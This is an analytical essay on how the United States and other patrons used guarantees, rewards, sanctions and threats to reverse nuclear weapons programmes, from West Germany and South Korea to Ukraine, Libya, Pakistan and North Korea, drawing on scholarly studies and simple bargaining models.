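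Miller and Lanoszka agree that it is easier to prevent a nuclear programme than to reverse one, which is the point that matters most for the six cases. Miller argues that a state that has started a programme has already judged that it can bear the penalties. Lanoszka argues that an ally that starts one has usually lost confidence in its patron, and the patron must restore that confidence while whatever destroyed it is often still there. He adds that when the ally does not depend on the patron's money and technology, its programme may end for reasons that have little to do with the patron. Australia, for example, sought nuclear weapons because it doubted that American promises had enough military force behind them, and gave up the project when the Labor Party came to power.

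Miller allows an exception to his thesis. He concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and underestimated the risk of sanctions when it began. South Korea fits this description well, since Park's officials seem not to have expected the Americans to put a reactor loan at risk over a small French plant.

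### West Germany: threatened, reassured or outvoted?

West Germany is the case where scholars disagree most directly about threats to an ally. Its first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, as part of the terms for rearming and joining NATO. Within a few years the promise looked less secure. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on ground forces, and the American press reported plans for large troop withdrawals from Europe. Shortly afterwards, according to Lanoszka, West Germany joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons.

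The United States could not easily calm West German fears by adding to what it already provided. According to declassified papers at the National Security Archive, US ambassador George McGhee called West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the American weapons deployed there. Washington tried several schemes for sharing nuclear forces within the alliance, with little success.

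In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy uses the history of West Germany from 1954 to 1969 to argue that guarantees are not always enough, and that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Miller (2016) sets out the logic in a review of the article. An ally in a dangerous place can never be fully confident in its patron, now or in the future, so reassurance alone will leave it interested in a bomb. The patron therefore threatens to leave, but also assures the ally that its protection will continue if the ally complies.

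In theory, this explains how a threat to leave could ease an ally's fear of abandonment, because the ally can keep the protection by giving up the programme. The survey of NATO experts gives the idea some indirect support, since a conditional threat alarmed them less than unconditional abandonment. But the condition in that survey was higher defence spending, whereas Gerzhoy describes threats to leave unless the ally stops a weapons programme.

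Lanoszka, who studied the same case in the archives, doubts that American coercion was decisive. The United States struggled to turn its economic power into West German concessions in the 1960s, and he thinks domestic politics better explains West German decisions about the NPT. The timing of the signing supports him. Lyndon Johnson discussed the treaty at length with Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger in April 1967, but Kiesinger never approved it. Payne's *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (2026) describes a bitter argument inside West Germany. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, led the opponents because he feared that the country would be "boxed in", and the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, led the supporters. Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and his government signed the treaty in November, though American leverage can hardly have changed much in those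 two months.

Signing the NPT was only part of West German restraint, since Kiesinger's government refused to sign and still did not build a bomb. American threats may well have helped keep every West German government from building one, including those that most disliked the treaty. The election explains when the country formally promised not to. West Germany also kept enrichment or reprocessing plants, which it has had since 1964, and it did not ratify the treaty until 1975, after it had obtained an inspection agreement it could accept.

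### Rewards for states that have already started

Most research on guarantees and sanctions examines why states start weapons programmes. Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* examines what makes a state with a programme cut it back or speed it up, using data from 1945 to 2012. She counts closing or shrinking an enrichment or reprocessing plant as roll-back, and opening or enlarging one as proliferation. She then compares what states did in the year after they faced a given policy with what they did when they had not faced it.

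| Policy | Cut back: without it | Cut back: with it | Expanded: without it | Expanded: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 5.1% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Limited defence agreement, such as a promise not to attack | 6.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Sanctions over the nuclear programme | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
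| Military threat demanding a concession | 8.1% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |
| Attack or other military dispute | 6.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 16.2% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best, that one-off payments such as aid do little, and that coercion often backfires because it confirms the fear that made the state want a bomb. Some of the raw percentages rest on very few cases. The 23.1 per cent for military threats, for example, comes from six expansions in twenty-six country-years.

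The results weaken once she controls for the other policies in force, the period and the state's past behaviour. Nuclear cooperation agreements are still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of roll-back, but the apparent benefit of defence agreements and harm of sanctions are no longer distinguishable from chance. Military disputes nearly double the odds of expansion, but they multiply the odds of roll-back by 2.8, more than cooperation does. Some of that increase comes from bombing, because a destroyed plant counts as roll-back even if the government immediately starts rebuilding it.

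The sample is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how weaker states respond to offers. Petrovics's tally by country shows 103 years of roll-back, of which 58 belong to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and only 45 to all other states. The percentages in her comparison are based on 77, so at least 32 of those must be cases in which an established nuclear power closed a plant without being induced to disarm, perhaps because it already had more material than it needed.

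There is also evidence that nuclear assistance is a risky reward. In their introduction to a collection of statistical studies, Gartzke and Kroenig highlight Brown and Kaplow's finding that the IAEA's technical cooperation programmes, which help members with civil nuclear projects, increase the probability of proliferation. This need not contradict Petrovics, because help can give a state both a reason to behave and the knowledge to build a bomb. For example, the United States was India's leading supplier of nuclear technology from 1955 to 1965, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

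Reardon reached a more qualified version of Petrovics's conclusion from detailed histories of South Korea, Libya and North Korea. He found that inducements worked in all three, while threats worked on South Korea, an ally, but led to escalation in Libya and North Korea. He attributes this to domestic politics, arguing that an offer works if it strengthens the people in the target government who want a deal, and that threats from an enemy tend to strengthen their opponents. The defeat of Libya's hard-liners before its deal fits this explanation. However, three cases are few, and he counts North Korea's 1994 deal as a success.

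Rupal Mehta's book *Delaying Doomsday* argues for combining rewards with threats. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, she finds that states are most likely to reverse their nuclear programmes when the United States offers rewards that let their leaders save face, threatens or imposes sanctions if the programme continues, and keeps the possibility of war in the background. Her evidence is a statistical analysis and case studies of India, Iran and North Korea. The reviewer objects that she records sanctions only as present or absent, so freezing a few officials' bank accounts counts the same as cutting a country off from world trade. He also asks whether the threat of war helped create some of the programmes it was supposed to end. In Libya, it strengthened the motive for seeking nuclear weapons after the 1986 air raids.

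Jacob (2023) compared Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes played a significant intermediary role in ending nuclear programmes, by limiting the resources available or changing the government's motives.

Coe doubts that threats and rewards can be ranked in general. Sanctions lower the value of having a nuclear programme and inducements raise the value of not having one, so in principle both should work under the same conditions, when they are large and credible enough. They are less alike in practice, because a patron spends almost nothing on a threat that works but has to deliver a promised reward. Rewards also give other states a reason to start a programme so that they can trade it away.

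### How patrons' choices distort the record

Patrons choose which states to protect, pay or punish partly by guessing what will happen. A comparison between states that received an offer and states that did not may therefore mainly reflect those guesses rather than the effect of the offer. This selection bias can make offers look either more or less effective than they are.

Offers probably look more effective than they are. Governments prefer not to risk money and prestige on a deal they expect to fail, so they make offers to states that are already inclined to accept, as Kazakhstan was when it sold its uranium. A state that signs a civil nuclear cooperation agreement has usually shown some willingness to accept inspections, and it might have closed a plant even without the agreement.

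Sanctions and force probably look less effective than they are, both for the reason Miller gives and because patrons keep their harshest measures for the most stubborn governments. If a study finds more proliferation after military threats, the reason may be that patrons threaten states whose programmes are already advancing quickly. Petrovics tries to correct for this by looking at behaviour a year after the policy and controlling for past expansion, but a patron may know things about a programme's direction that are missing from the data.

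The bias in the evidence on guarantees is harder to judge. Patrons give their firmest protection to the allies in most danger, which are also the most likely to want a bomb. They have reason to reassure an ally more when it could credibly pursue its own weapons. Both tendencies would make guarantees look less effective than they are. Causation may also run the other way, as Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees*, because an ally's nuclear progress can lead its patron to strengthen its commitment. The opposite bias arises when patrons withhold guarantees from states they consider unreliable or unimportant, and some of these build weapons for reasons that protection would not have removed.

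Reiter's result on stationed nuclear weapons is less vulnerable to this problem than most. Records of foreign deployments from 1945 to 2000 suggest that nuclear powers placed weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and extend their own military reach, and that preventing proliferation played little part. If so, they were not choosing hosts they expected to stay non-nuclear. If anything, they chose threatened states, which should have been more interested in the bomb than others.

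### Pakistan: aircraft instead of a guarantee

Pakistan received large offers and still built the bomb. Its programme began in 1972, just after the country lost a war to India and its eastern half became Bangladesh. In 1974 its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme if it were "satisfied with our security requirements in conventional armaments" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016).

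In August 1976 Kissinger offered Bhutto about a hundred A-7 attack aircraft if Pakistan gave up the reprocessing plant it was buying from France. The offer was close to what Bhutto had described, but he turned it down. Carter dropped the offer the next year, and France backed out of the contract in 1978. Up to this point the story resembles South Korea's, but by then A. Q. Khan was building an enrichment plant in Pakistan with designs and parts from Europe, and no single supplier could stop that work.

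In April 1979 the United States cut off most aid to Pakistan over its uranium enrichment work, as American law required. Eight months later the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as "peanuts". In 1981 Reagan's administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years and to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. Pakistan continued its enrichment work and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

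Rewards and sanctions both failed in Pakistan, so the case does not show that one works better than the other. The United States had fairly little aid to withhold in 1979, and Pakistan hardly met Miller's condition that the target must depend on the United States. No American president offered to defend Pakistan against India, though only that might have eased its main fear. Monteiro and Debs would class Pakistan as a weak state without an ironclad guarantee and would expect it to build the bomb.

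### North Korea: a deal that held for eight years

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal that June after talks with the United States. In mid-1994 the Clinton administration was preparing UN sanctions and had studied an attack on the nuclear site at Yongbyon. The two countries signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea agreed to freeze a small working reactor, a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. The United States agreed to arrange for North Korea to receive two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. It would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. It also promised to move towards normal relations and to give a formal assurance that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North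 Korea.

Reardon credits the offers made to North Korea. Mehta's argument implies that threats mattered more, since North Korea accepted within months of a real danger of war. The sequence is consistent with both explanations, because the Clinton administration did not make its full offer until the crisis had frightened everyone involved, including the Americans.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) describes the plutonium freeze as successful for eight years. North Korea violated the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment programme, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed meeting its own commitments. In late 2002 the Bush administration confronted North Korea over the enrichment, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted the small reactor. It never finished the two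 larger ones, which would have produced far more plutonium.

Whether the offer failed therefore depends on the year. In Petrovics's data, North Korea has one year of roll-back and three of expansion in five decades, and any method that scores behaviour year by year will count a freeze as a success and miss its collapse. She estimates that a package of cooperation would have raised the probability of roll-back by 25 per cent in 2005, when North Korea was again asking for security assurances and nuclear energy. Her estimate assumes that North Korea, which had just declared that it had nuclear weapons, would have responded like the average of other states, many of them rich nuclear powers, and that the United States would have delivered what it promised. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, a few months after the consortium building the two light-water reactors abandoned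 them.

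## How large an advantage did the patron need, and what did the offer have to be worth?

The United States was far richer and stronger than Pakistan and North Korea, which both built the bomb anyway, and it had a similar advantage over the six states that stopped. Comparing their bargains gives some idea of what else the patron needed and how much it had to offer.

### The six bargains side by side

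The table gives the size of the American economy relative to each recipient's, using World Bank figures at market exchange rates. American output comes from *Gross Domestic Product for United States* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's data service, which has matching pages for South Korea, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Libya. Taiwan's output comes from Trading Economics for 1980, used in place of a figure for 1977, the year of the shutdown, and from CEIC's *Taiwan Gross Domestic Products* for 1987.

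| Recipient | US economy, times larger | What it could not easily get elsewhere | Distance from a usable weapon | Protection | Rewards in money | How long the patron had to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | 77 (1975), 63 (1976) | Credit and fuel for American reactors; defence against the North | Early design work, no plutonium | Treaty, troops, American nuclear weapons on its soil | $249 million in credit and guarantees that it stood to lose | Indefinitely |
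| Taiwan, 1977 and 1988 | 68 (1980), 46 (1987) | Reactor fuel, advanced arms, its largest export market | Aimed by 1985 to be 3–6 months away, but had separated no plutonium at its secret plant | Treaty until 1980, then no duty to defend | No cash; continued sales of arms and fuel | Indefinitely |
| Ukraine, 1994 | 139 | Russian launch codes, warhead servicing and gas; American backing for loans | About 1,900 strategic warheads that it could not launch | Assurances only | $1.1–1.2 billion, plus reactor fuel | Several years for fuel and aid; indefinitely for respect of borders |
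| Kazakhstan, 1994 | 343 | Russian launch codes and pipelines; Western oil investment | About 1,410 warheads that it could not launch; uranium for about 20 bombs | Assurances only | $396 million, plus $10–25 million for the uranium | Several years for aid; indefinitely for respect of borders |
| Belarus, 1993–96 | 488 (1994) | Russian launch codes | 81 missiles that it could not launch | Assurances only | Less than Kazakhstan | Several years for aid; indefinitely for respect of borders |
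| Libya, 2003 | 436 | An end to American sanctions; American oil technology | Years away, no enriched uranium | None from the United States; a British letter in 2006 | No cash; sanctions relief | Two and a half years for relief and recognition; indefinitely for restraint |

The ratios are rough because a change in the exchange rate can alter them a lot. The American economy was 310 times the size of Libya's in 2001 and 534 times in 2002, after Libya devalued its currency. South Korea's ratio fell by almost a fifth in one year.

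Even so, the ratio is a poor guide to when a state gave way. The American economy was already about 190 times the size of Libya's in 1986, when American air raids made Gaddafi want the bomb more, and about 300 times as large by 1995, when Libya decided to step up its programme. Taiwan stopped for good when the ratio was 46 to 1. That is not a minimum, since South Korea still has no bomb and the American economy was only about sixteen times the size of South Korea's in 2023.

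The size of the patron's advantage may have affected the kind of offer more than the outcome. Phillips argues that great powers threaten a would-be proliferator with sanctions when they can impose them, and strengthen their guarantees when they can't. American policy towards South Korea fits this well. In 1975 American officials threatened to withhold a reactor loan. In 2023, when South Korea was rich enough to build reactors for export, Biden offered it a voice in nuclear planning.

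The money was small relative to both sides' economies. South Korea stood to lose credit worth a little over 1 per cent of its annual output. The money promised to Ukraine was worth slightly more than 2 per cent of its output in 1994, and the money promised to Kazakhstan slightly less than 2 per cent. The $700 million the United States intended for Ukraine was about one-hundredth of 1 per cent of American output. Libya was paying out money when it gave up its programme, and its $2.7 billion settlement with the Lockerbie families was about a tenth of its output in 2003. Pakistan, which was promised no protection against India, got the biggest package, $3.2 billion over six years, though Reagan was paying mainly for help in Afghanistan.

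How much a patron had to offer depended on how good the alternative to renunciation looked to the state, and had little to do with how many weapons the state gave up.

### When a state should accept

A government weighing an offer is comparing what it would get by stopping with what it would get by going on. It should accept if

*p* × *S* + *R* > *q* × *W* − *C* − *F*

- *p* is the chance, in the recipient's own judgement, that the patron will keep its promise of protection.
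- *S* is what that protection would be worth if the patron kept the promise.
- *R* is the value of the rewards.
- *q* is the chance that the programme will produce a usable weapon.
- *W* is what such a weapon would be worth, so *q* × *W* is its expected value.
- *C* is the cost of building and keeping it.
- *F* is the penalties that the recipient would suffer by going on and escape by stopping.

Suppose a finished weapon is worth 100 points to a state and its programme has a 60 per cent chance of success, giving an expected value of 60. After subtracting 15 for the programme's cost and 10 for likely penalties, continuing is worth 35. The patron offers protection worth 60 and rewards worth 10. If the state thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the patron would defend it, the offer is worth 42 + 10 = 52, and the state should accept. At 30 per cent, the offer is worth 28, and the state should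 refuse. The two options are equal when the state puts the chance of being defended at about 42 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative.

Adding 10 points of reward lowers the break-even trust to 25 per cent, and so does adding 10 points of penalty. Reducing the programme's chance of success has a larger effect the more the state values the weapon. If a supplier backs out and the chance drops from 60 to 40 per cent, the programme's expected value falls by 20 points for a state that values the bomb at 100 and by 40 points for one that values it at 200. Cutting off supplies therefore has the most effect on the states that most want a bomb, which are the ones a fixed reward is least likely to persuade.

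The post-Soviet states had little to gain by keeping nuclear weapons. Ukraine could not launch its missiles, and an independent force, if it cost $10 billion, would have taken about a fifth of the country's 1994 output. Ukraine also faced isolation if it kept the warheads, so a modest reward with almost no protection was enough. Kazakhstan and Belarus had even less reason to keep theirs. Pakistan had much more reason to continue its program after 1976. It had lost its eastern wing and more than half its people in 1971, it had Khan's enrichment designs, and after 1979 it had little reason to fear a patron that needed its help.

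South Korea's history shows why *p* has to be the recipient's estimate. Lanoszka reports that in mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States extend to South Korea the nuclear umbrella it already gave Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that umbrella, as well as American nuclear weapons on its soil. The United States could still use the penalties that had stopped the French plant, but Carter's plan to withdraw the troops had lowered South Korea's trust.

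South Korea and Taiwan already had a patron's protection, so a threat to remove it can count in the formula either as a penalty for continuing the weapons program or as part of what the state keeps by stopping, but not as both.

### Penalties that a state cannot escape

A threat counts in *F* only if stopping the weapons programme would remove it. In the example, a state that expects the same 10 points of punishment whether or not it stops should leave them out, which raises the break-even trust to 58 per cent.

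Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, notes that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. He thinks that targets often believe the threat completely but doubt that giving way would end it, whereas the usual explanation is that the threats were too weak or the target thought they were a bluff. He calls this problem the assurance dilemma, since the steps that make a threat convincing also make it harder to believe that the coercer will hold back after the target complies. Very strong states have the most trouble with this. Since 1987, American National Security Strategy documents have contained, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances that compliance would be rewarded with restraint.

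He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. It may face several demands at once, so conceding one leaves the others unresolved. It may face several coercers, or factions within one government, and not know who controls the punishment. And its concession may reveal a secret that invites new threats. To address these problems, a coercer can tie each penalty to a single demand, control potential spoilers and tell the target what the coercer has already found out.

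Libya got all of these. The Americans and British let the UN sanctions over Lockerbie end before the weapons dispute was settled, Bush kept his hard-liners away from the talks, and Kappes and Allen showed Kusa the evidence of the centrifuge shipment in private. Because they already had this evidence, Gaddafi also had less to confess. The Iraq war may have made the threat more frightening, but it also made assurances harder to believe.

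### Why a patron would go on paying

The formula treats the bargain as a single exchange, so it leaves out the commitment problem. This problem arises because the recipient stops its nuclear weapons program at once, while the patron has to keep its side of the bargain for years.

In "The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements", a chapter of *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), Spaniel asks whether deals that trade concessions for nuclear restraint can last. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly, with no final round, and the weaker one can pay to build nuclear weapons at any point. The weaker state gets nothing for its restraint if the stronger one can credibly threaten preventive war, or if building costs too much to be worthwhile. Between these extremes, the stronger state immediately offers enough concessions that the weaker one agrees not to build.

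A simplified version shows why neither side cheats. Let *b* be the smallest yearly payment that keeps the recipient from building, *w* what it could demand each year once it had the weapon, *C* the cost of building, and *d* the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If it keeps the deal, it receives *b* every year, which is worth *b* / (1 − *d*) in total. If it cheats, it pockets this year's payment, spends *C*, and gets *w* from next year onwards, worth *b* − *C* + *dw* / (1 − *d*). Setting the two equal gives

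*b* = *w* − *C* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

Suppose, again for illustration, that the two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The recipient gets 30 now and could demand 50 with a bomb, which costs 100 to build. Benefits next year count for 90 per cent as much as benefits this year. The smallest yearly share that would persuade the recipient not to build is then about 39. The two states share the money saved by not building the bomb. The recipient gets 9 more a year than it would have without the option to build, and the patron keeps 61 a year instead of the 50 it would have kept against a nuclear-armed rival.

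If the patron cuts the payment back to 30, it gains 9 for one year. The recipient then builds nuclear weapons, and the patron gets only 50 a year from then on. Over time the patron would have 610 by paying and 520 by cheating, so it pays. It has this reason to pay only while the recipient can still build weapons. If the recipient has lost that ability, the patron can cut the payment to 30 and keep the extra 9 every year.

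*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, finds that in its model the recipient does best if the bomb is affordable but unpleasant to build. If the bomb is very cheap, the patron has to pay almost as much as it would concede to a nuclear-armed state, so it has little reason to offer a deal. In the example, a building cost of 10 would raise the payment to 49 and leave the patron 1 better off than if the recipient had the bomb. A cost of 200 would lower the payment below the 30 that the recipient already gets, so the patron would offer nothing.

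In Spaniel's model, the recipient keeps its ability to build nuclear weapons. According to *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (CISAC, 2016), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford, a deal can break down if the state expects to lose that ability later. It would expect the payments to stop then, so it has a reason to build while it can. Ukraine was in a similar position because its warheads were ageing and it could not replace them, so its best course was to sell them fairly soon.

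### Early deals and late deals

In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that the two sides can make such a deal only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. They also find that deals come either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, and rarely in between. Sanctions are enough to enforce an early deal. A late deal needs the threat of immediate conflict, but it also has to be more generous, because the state is giving up more. This may explain why deals are rare in the middle period. By then, sanctions may no longer outweigh the value of the programme, but an attack isn't yet believable, because the stronger state can still wait. In their earlier model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the stronger state does wait if there is no deal, watching the programme and attacking when a weapon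 seems imminent.

Bas and Coe's theory fits North Korea best. The United States let the programme run until 1994, came close to war, and then offered reactors and fuel oil on a scale it had never offered Park Chung-hee. The theory also implies a risk for patrons, because a state that expects a better offer later will turn down the early one and keep working on its programme. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports their predictions.

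Taiwan fits the model less well, because the model describes a state independent enough to win concessions from its rival. The 1988 shutdown came much later in Taiwan's programme than the 1977 one, but the United States demanded more and offered nothing extra. Taiwan depended on the United States for fuel, arms and trade, and an unfinished bomb would have been useless against China.

In his doctoral thesis, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), Volpe disagrees about the value of waiting, arguing that a state gets the most out of its nuclear technology when it has only just learned to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. After that, each step towards the bomb makes the threat stronger but the promise to stop harder to believe, so the state has to give up more to prove its good faith. Programmes also become harder to reverse as they grow. In his account, Japan in the 1960s used the prospect of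 a Japanese bomb to help get back Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War. North Korea was more willing to make a promise in 1994 than in 2007, when it resisted disabling a much larger programme.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bas and Coe describe what the patron has to offer, while Volpe describes what the recipient has left after what it gives up to make itself believed. Neither says that a state gains by building a finished weapon and then trading it away. Volpe also quotes a CIA study from December 1975, during the dispute over Park's French plant, in which the CIA predicted that states would increasingly "exploit their threshold positions".

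### Ways to make a promise hold

A patron that wants a state to value its offer fully has to give that state some reason to expect the promised benefits after it gives up the weapon.

Exchanging things in instalments limits what either side can lose. Ukraine sent its strategic warheads to Russia over roughly 28 months. At an even rate, that would be about 70 a month, so if Russia had defaulted on the fuel, Ukraine would have lost one month's warheads rather than the whole arsenal. Libya's sanctions relief also came in stages. The method works only for things that can be divided, such as fuel, money or permits, and a defence against invasion can't be. The last instalment is a weak point, since once everything is handed over there is nothing left to withhold. The dispute over Russia's debt relief in May 1996 came just before the final shipments, when Ukraine was about to lose its leverage.

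Stationing troops helps with the part of the promise that can't be divided, because it leaves the patron less freedom to stay out of a war. Lanoszka adds that these troops can fight as well as act as a tripwire, and that the joint planning that comes with them helps the patron restrain its ally. A patron will be more willing to promise protection if it isn't afraid of being dragged into a war of the ally's choosing. In the worked example, raising trust from 30 to 60 per cent would lift the value of the offer from 28 to 46, and the ally would accept it instead of refusing. A president can still order the troops home, as Nixon did and Carter tried to, but a withdrawal is visible and takes months or years, so the ally gets a warning that a written promise alone wouldn't give it.

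A recipient can also keep some ability to build the weapon later, which in Spaniel's model is why the patron keeps providing rewards. South Korea, which could build a first device an estimated year or so after deciding to, has kept more of this ability than any of the other five, and in 2023 it used the prospect of a bomb to get a better promise. Ukraine and Libya kept too little to threaten to start again when the patron's interest faded. The comparison is imperfect because the United States has had other reasons to stay in South Korea, including China.

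Volpe describes a dilemma in which latent capability also makes the patron suspect the recipient. Inspections are the usual answer. Benson and Wen (2012) compared two formal models, one in which states can arm in secret and one in which others can verify their activities. Ambiguity helped both sides only under limited conditions. In most circumstances inspections made peace and restraint more likely, and a state could gain nothing through ambiguity that it could not also gain under inspection. So a recipient has little to lose by opening its plants to inspectors, provided that it is allowed to keep them. Volpe also suggests limits on how quickly a state could produce bomb material, and mediation by a third party. Kofi Annan played roughly that role when he gave Gaddafi a written assurance over the Lockerbie trial.

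None of these measures was available for the promise that mattered most to Ukraine, Russia's pledge to respect its borders.

### Strength, wealth or supply?

The rewards were so small that a much poorer patron than the United States could have afforded them. American wealth mattered more because it made the United States the lender, export market and source of investment that other governments did not want to lose. This gave it leverage over South Korea and Taiwan, and eventually over Libya, but that leverage did not grow in proportion to the gap in economic output.

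American military strength mattered most to South Korea and Taiwan, because only the United States could protect them. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, thinks the United States can still keep Japan and South Korea from building a bomb by protecting them. He argues that leverage against an adversary depends on imposing economic pain and credibly promising to end it. American strength mattered little to the three post-Soviet states, which got no defence commitment, and the use of force against Libya in 1986 made the problem worse.

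Control of something scarce is the most plausible explanation for why some states renounced nuclear weapons and others did not. The six that renounced them all lacked an essential part of a working deterrent, and someone who wanted them to stop could withhold it. South Korea needed a French plant, Taiwan needed a way to separate plutonium without the Americans finding out, and Libya needed parts that came by ship. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had the warheads but not the codes to use them. Outsiders had lost that control in the two failures, since Pakistan had Khan's enrichment plant and North Korea had its own reactor and reprocessing plant.

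The finding rests on only eight cases and is partly true by definition, because a state that can't get the material can't build the bomb. But it explains the timing better than wealth or strength does. Park gave way when France and Canada stopped cooperating, and Libya when the *BBC China* was intercepted. Cutting off supply also took several governments, and Miller notes that American leverage from nuclear exports has shrunk along with the country's share of the market.

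Withholding an input did not remove the wish for a bomb. Taiwan went back to work after 1977, and Park let his missile engineers resume work the same year. South Korea did not restart its bomb program because it trusted its protector, at least most of the time, and controls on suppliers could not have replaced that trust.

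## What did Libya's fate and the invasions of Ukraine do to later offers?

A government weighing an offer of protection has to guess how the patron will behave years later, and its best evidence is how patrons have treated other states. That record has become much worse since 2011. Britain and the United States helped overthrow Gaddafi, Russia invaded Ukraine twice, and the United States abandoned a nuclear agreement with Iran and later bombed the country.

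### The air war over Libya

Libyans rose against Gaddafi in February 2011, soon after revolts had brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. By mid-March his forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. Two days later French jets began bombing government troops, American and British forces joined the campaign, and NATO soon took it over. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy near Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him.

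France had courted Muammar Gaddafi only a few years earlier. He met President Nicolas Sarkozy twice on a visit to Paris in December 2007, and Libya's reward for disarming included a $10 billion deal with France, according to *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea.

It is debatable whether the air war broke a promise. The United States had given Gaddafi no written assurance. Britain's 2006 letter ruled out force only in the terms of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise it, so Britain could argue that it had kept its promise. But the Council had authorised force only to protect civilians, and NATO kept bombing until the government fell. Bush and Blair had left office by then, and the leaders who decided to intervene had made Gaddafi no promises.

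Libya had received its main rewards by 2006 and had nothing left to withhold, so it had no way to make the NATO countries hesitate before bombing it. Högklint recounts that after the uprising, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told an interviewer that others should learn from Libya never to trust the NATO countries: "Over one night they change their mind, and they start bombing."

### North Korea's reading

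An analysis published on 38 North within days of the first strikes on Libya predicted that North Korea's leaders would see Gaddafi as the third ruler to disarm and suffer for it, after Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost the Soviet Union, and Saddam Hussein, who let inspectors in and was invaded anyway. It also predicted that anyone in Pyongyang who still favoured a deal would now keep quiet.

A few hours later the North Korean foreign ministry made nearly the same argument in public. Its spokesman said that Libya's disarmament had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", made attractive by talk of guaranteed security and better relations, according to the translation in The Japan Times (2016). Daily NK, a news site that covers North Korea, gives the phrase as "a mode of aggression". The spokesman concluded that a country could rely only on its own strength.

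Libya's fate probably did not change North Korea's policy. The country had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009 and had already refused to follow Libya's example, as the Korea specialist Scott Snyder noted for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR 2011). South Korea had tried hard to persuade it. In 2005 a Seoul newspaper reported that the foreign minister, Ban Ki-moon, had gone to Libya to ask Gaddafi to visit Pyongyang and talk Kim Jong Il into giving up his weapons. After the air war, North Korean diplomats could instead cite Gaddafi as a reason not to disarm, and that argument was hard to answer.

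The prediction that North Korea would not yield "an inch" was slightly too strong. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, North Korea agreed to suspend uranium enrichment at Yongbyon and its nuclear and long-range missile tests in return for American food aid. The agreement collapsed that spring when North Korea launched a rocket to put a satellite into orbit. North Korea has never since offered to hand over its weapons on Libya's terms. Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in December 2011, has said that he drew "a lesson from the Middle Eastern countries", according to the Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi*.

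### The quarrel over a "Libya model"

In spring 2018 Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un were preparing to meet in Singapore. On 28 April Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, who had opposed the quiet handling of Libya in 2003, told CBS that the administration was "looking at the Libya model". Davenport and Atlas (2018), in *'Libya Model' Upsets Summit Planning*, explain that he meant North Korea should quickly surrender its whole programme before receiving anything. Those terms were harsher than the ones Libya had accepted, since the United States began to lift its sanctions while the equipment was still leaving Libya.

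Kim Kye Gwan, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, replied on 16 May. In the official English text, reproduced in the Korea Policy Institute's *Imperiled DPRK-US Summit* (2018), he attacked the formula of "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards" and accused Bolton of wanting to impose "the destiny of Libya or Iraq" on North Korea. He also called the comparison absurd, because North Korea was a nuclear power and Libya had only been "at the initial stage of nuclear development". His point about Libya was fair, but it conflicts with the ministry's 2011 statement, which spoke of Libya "giving up its nuclear arms".

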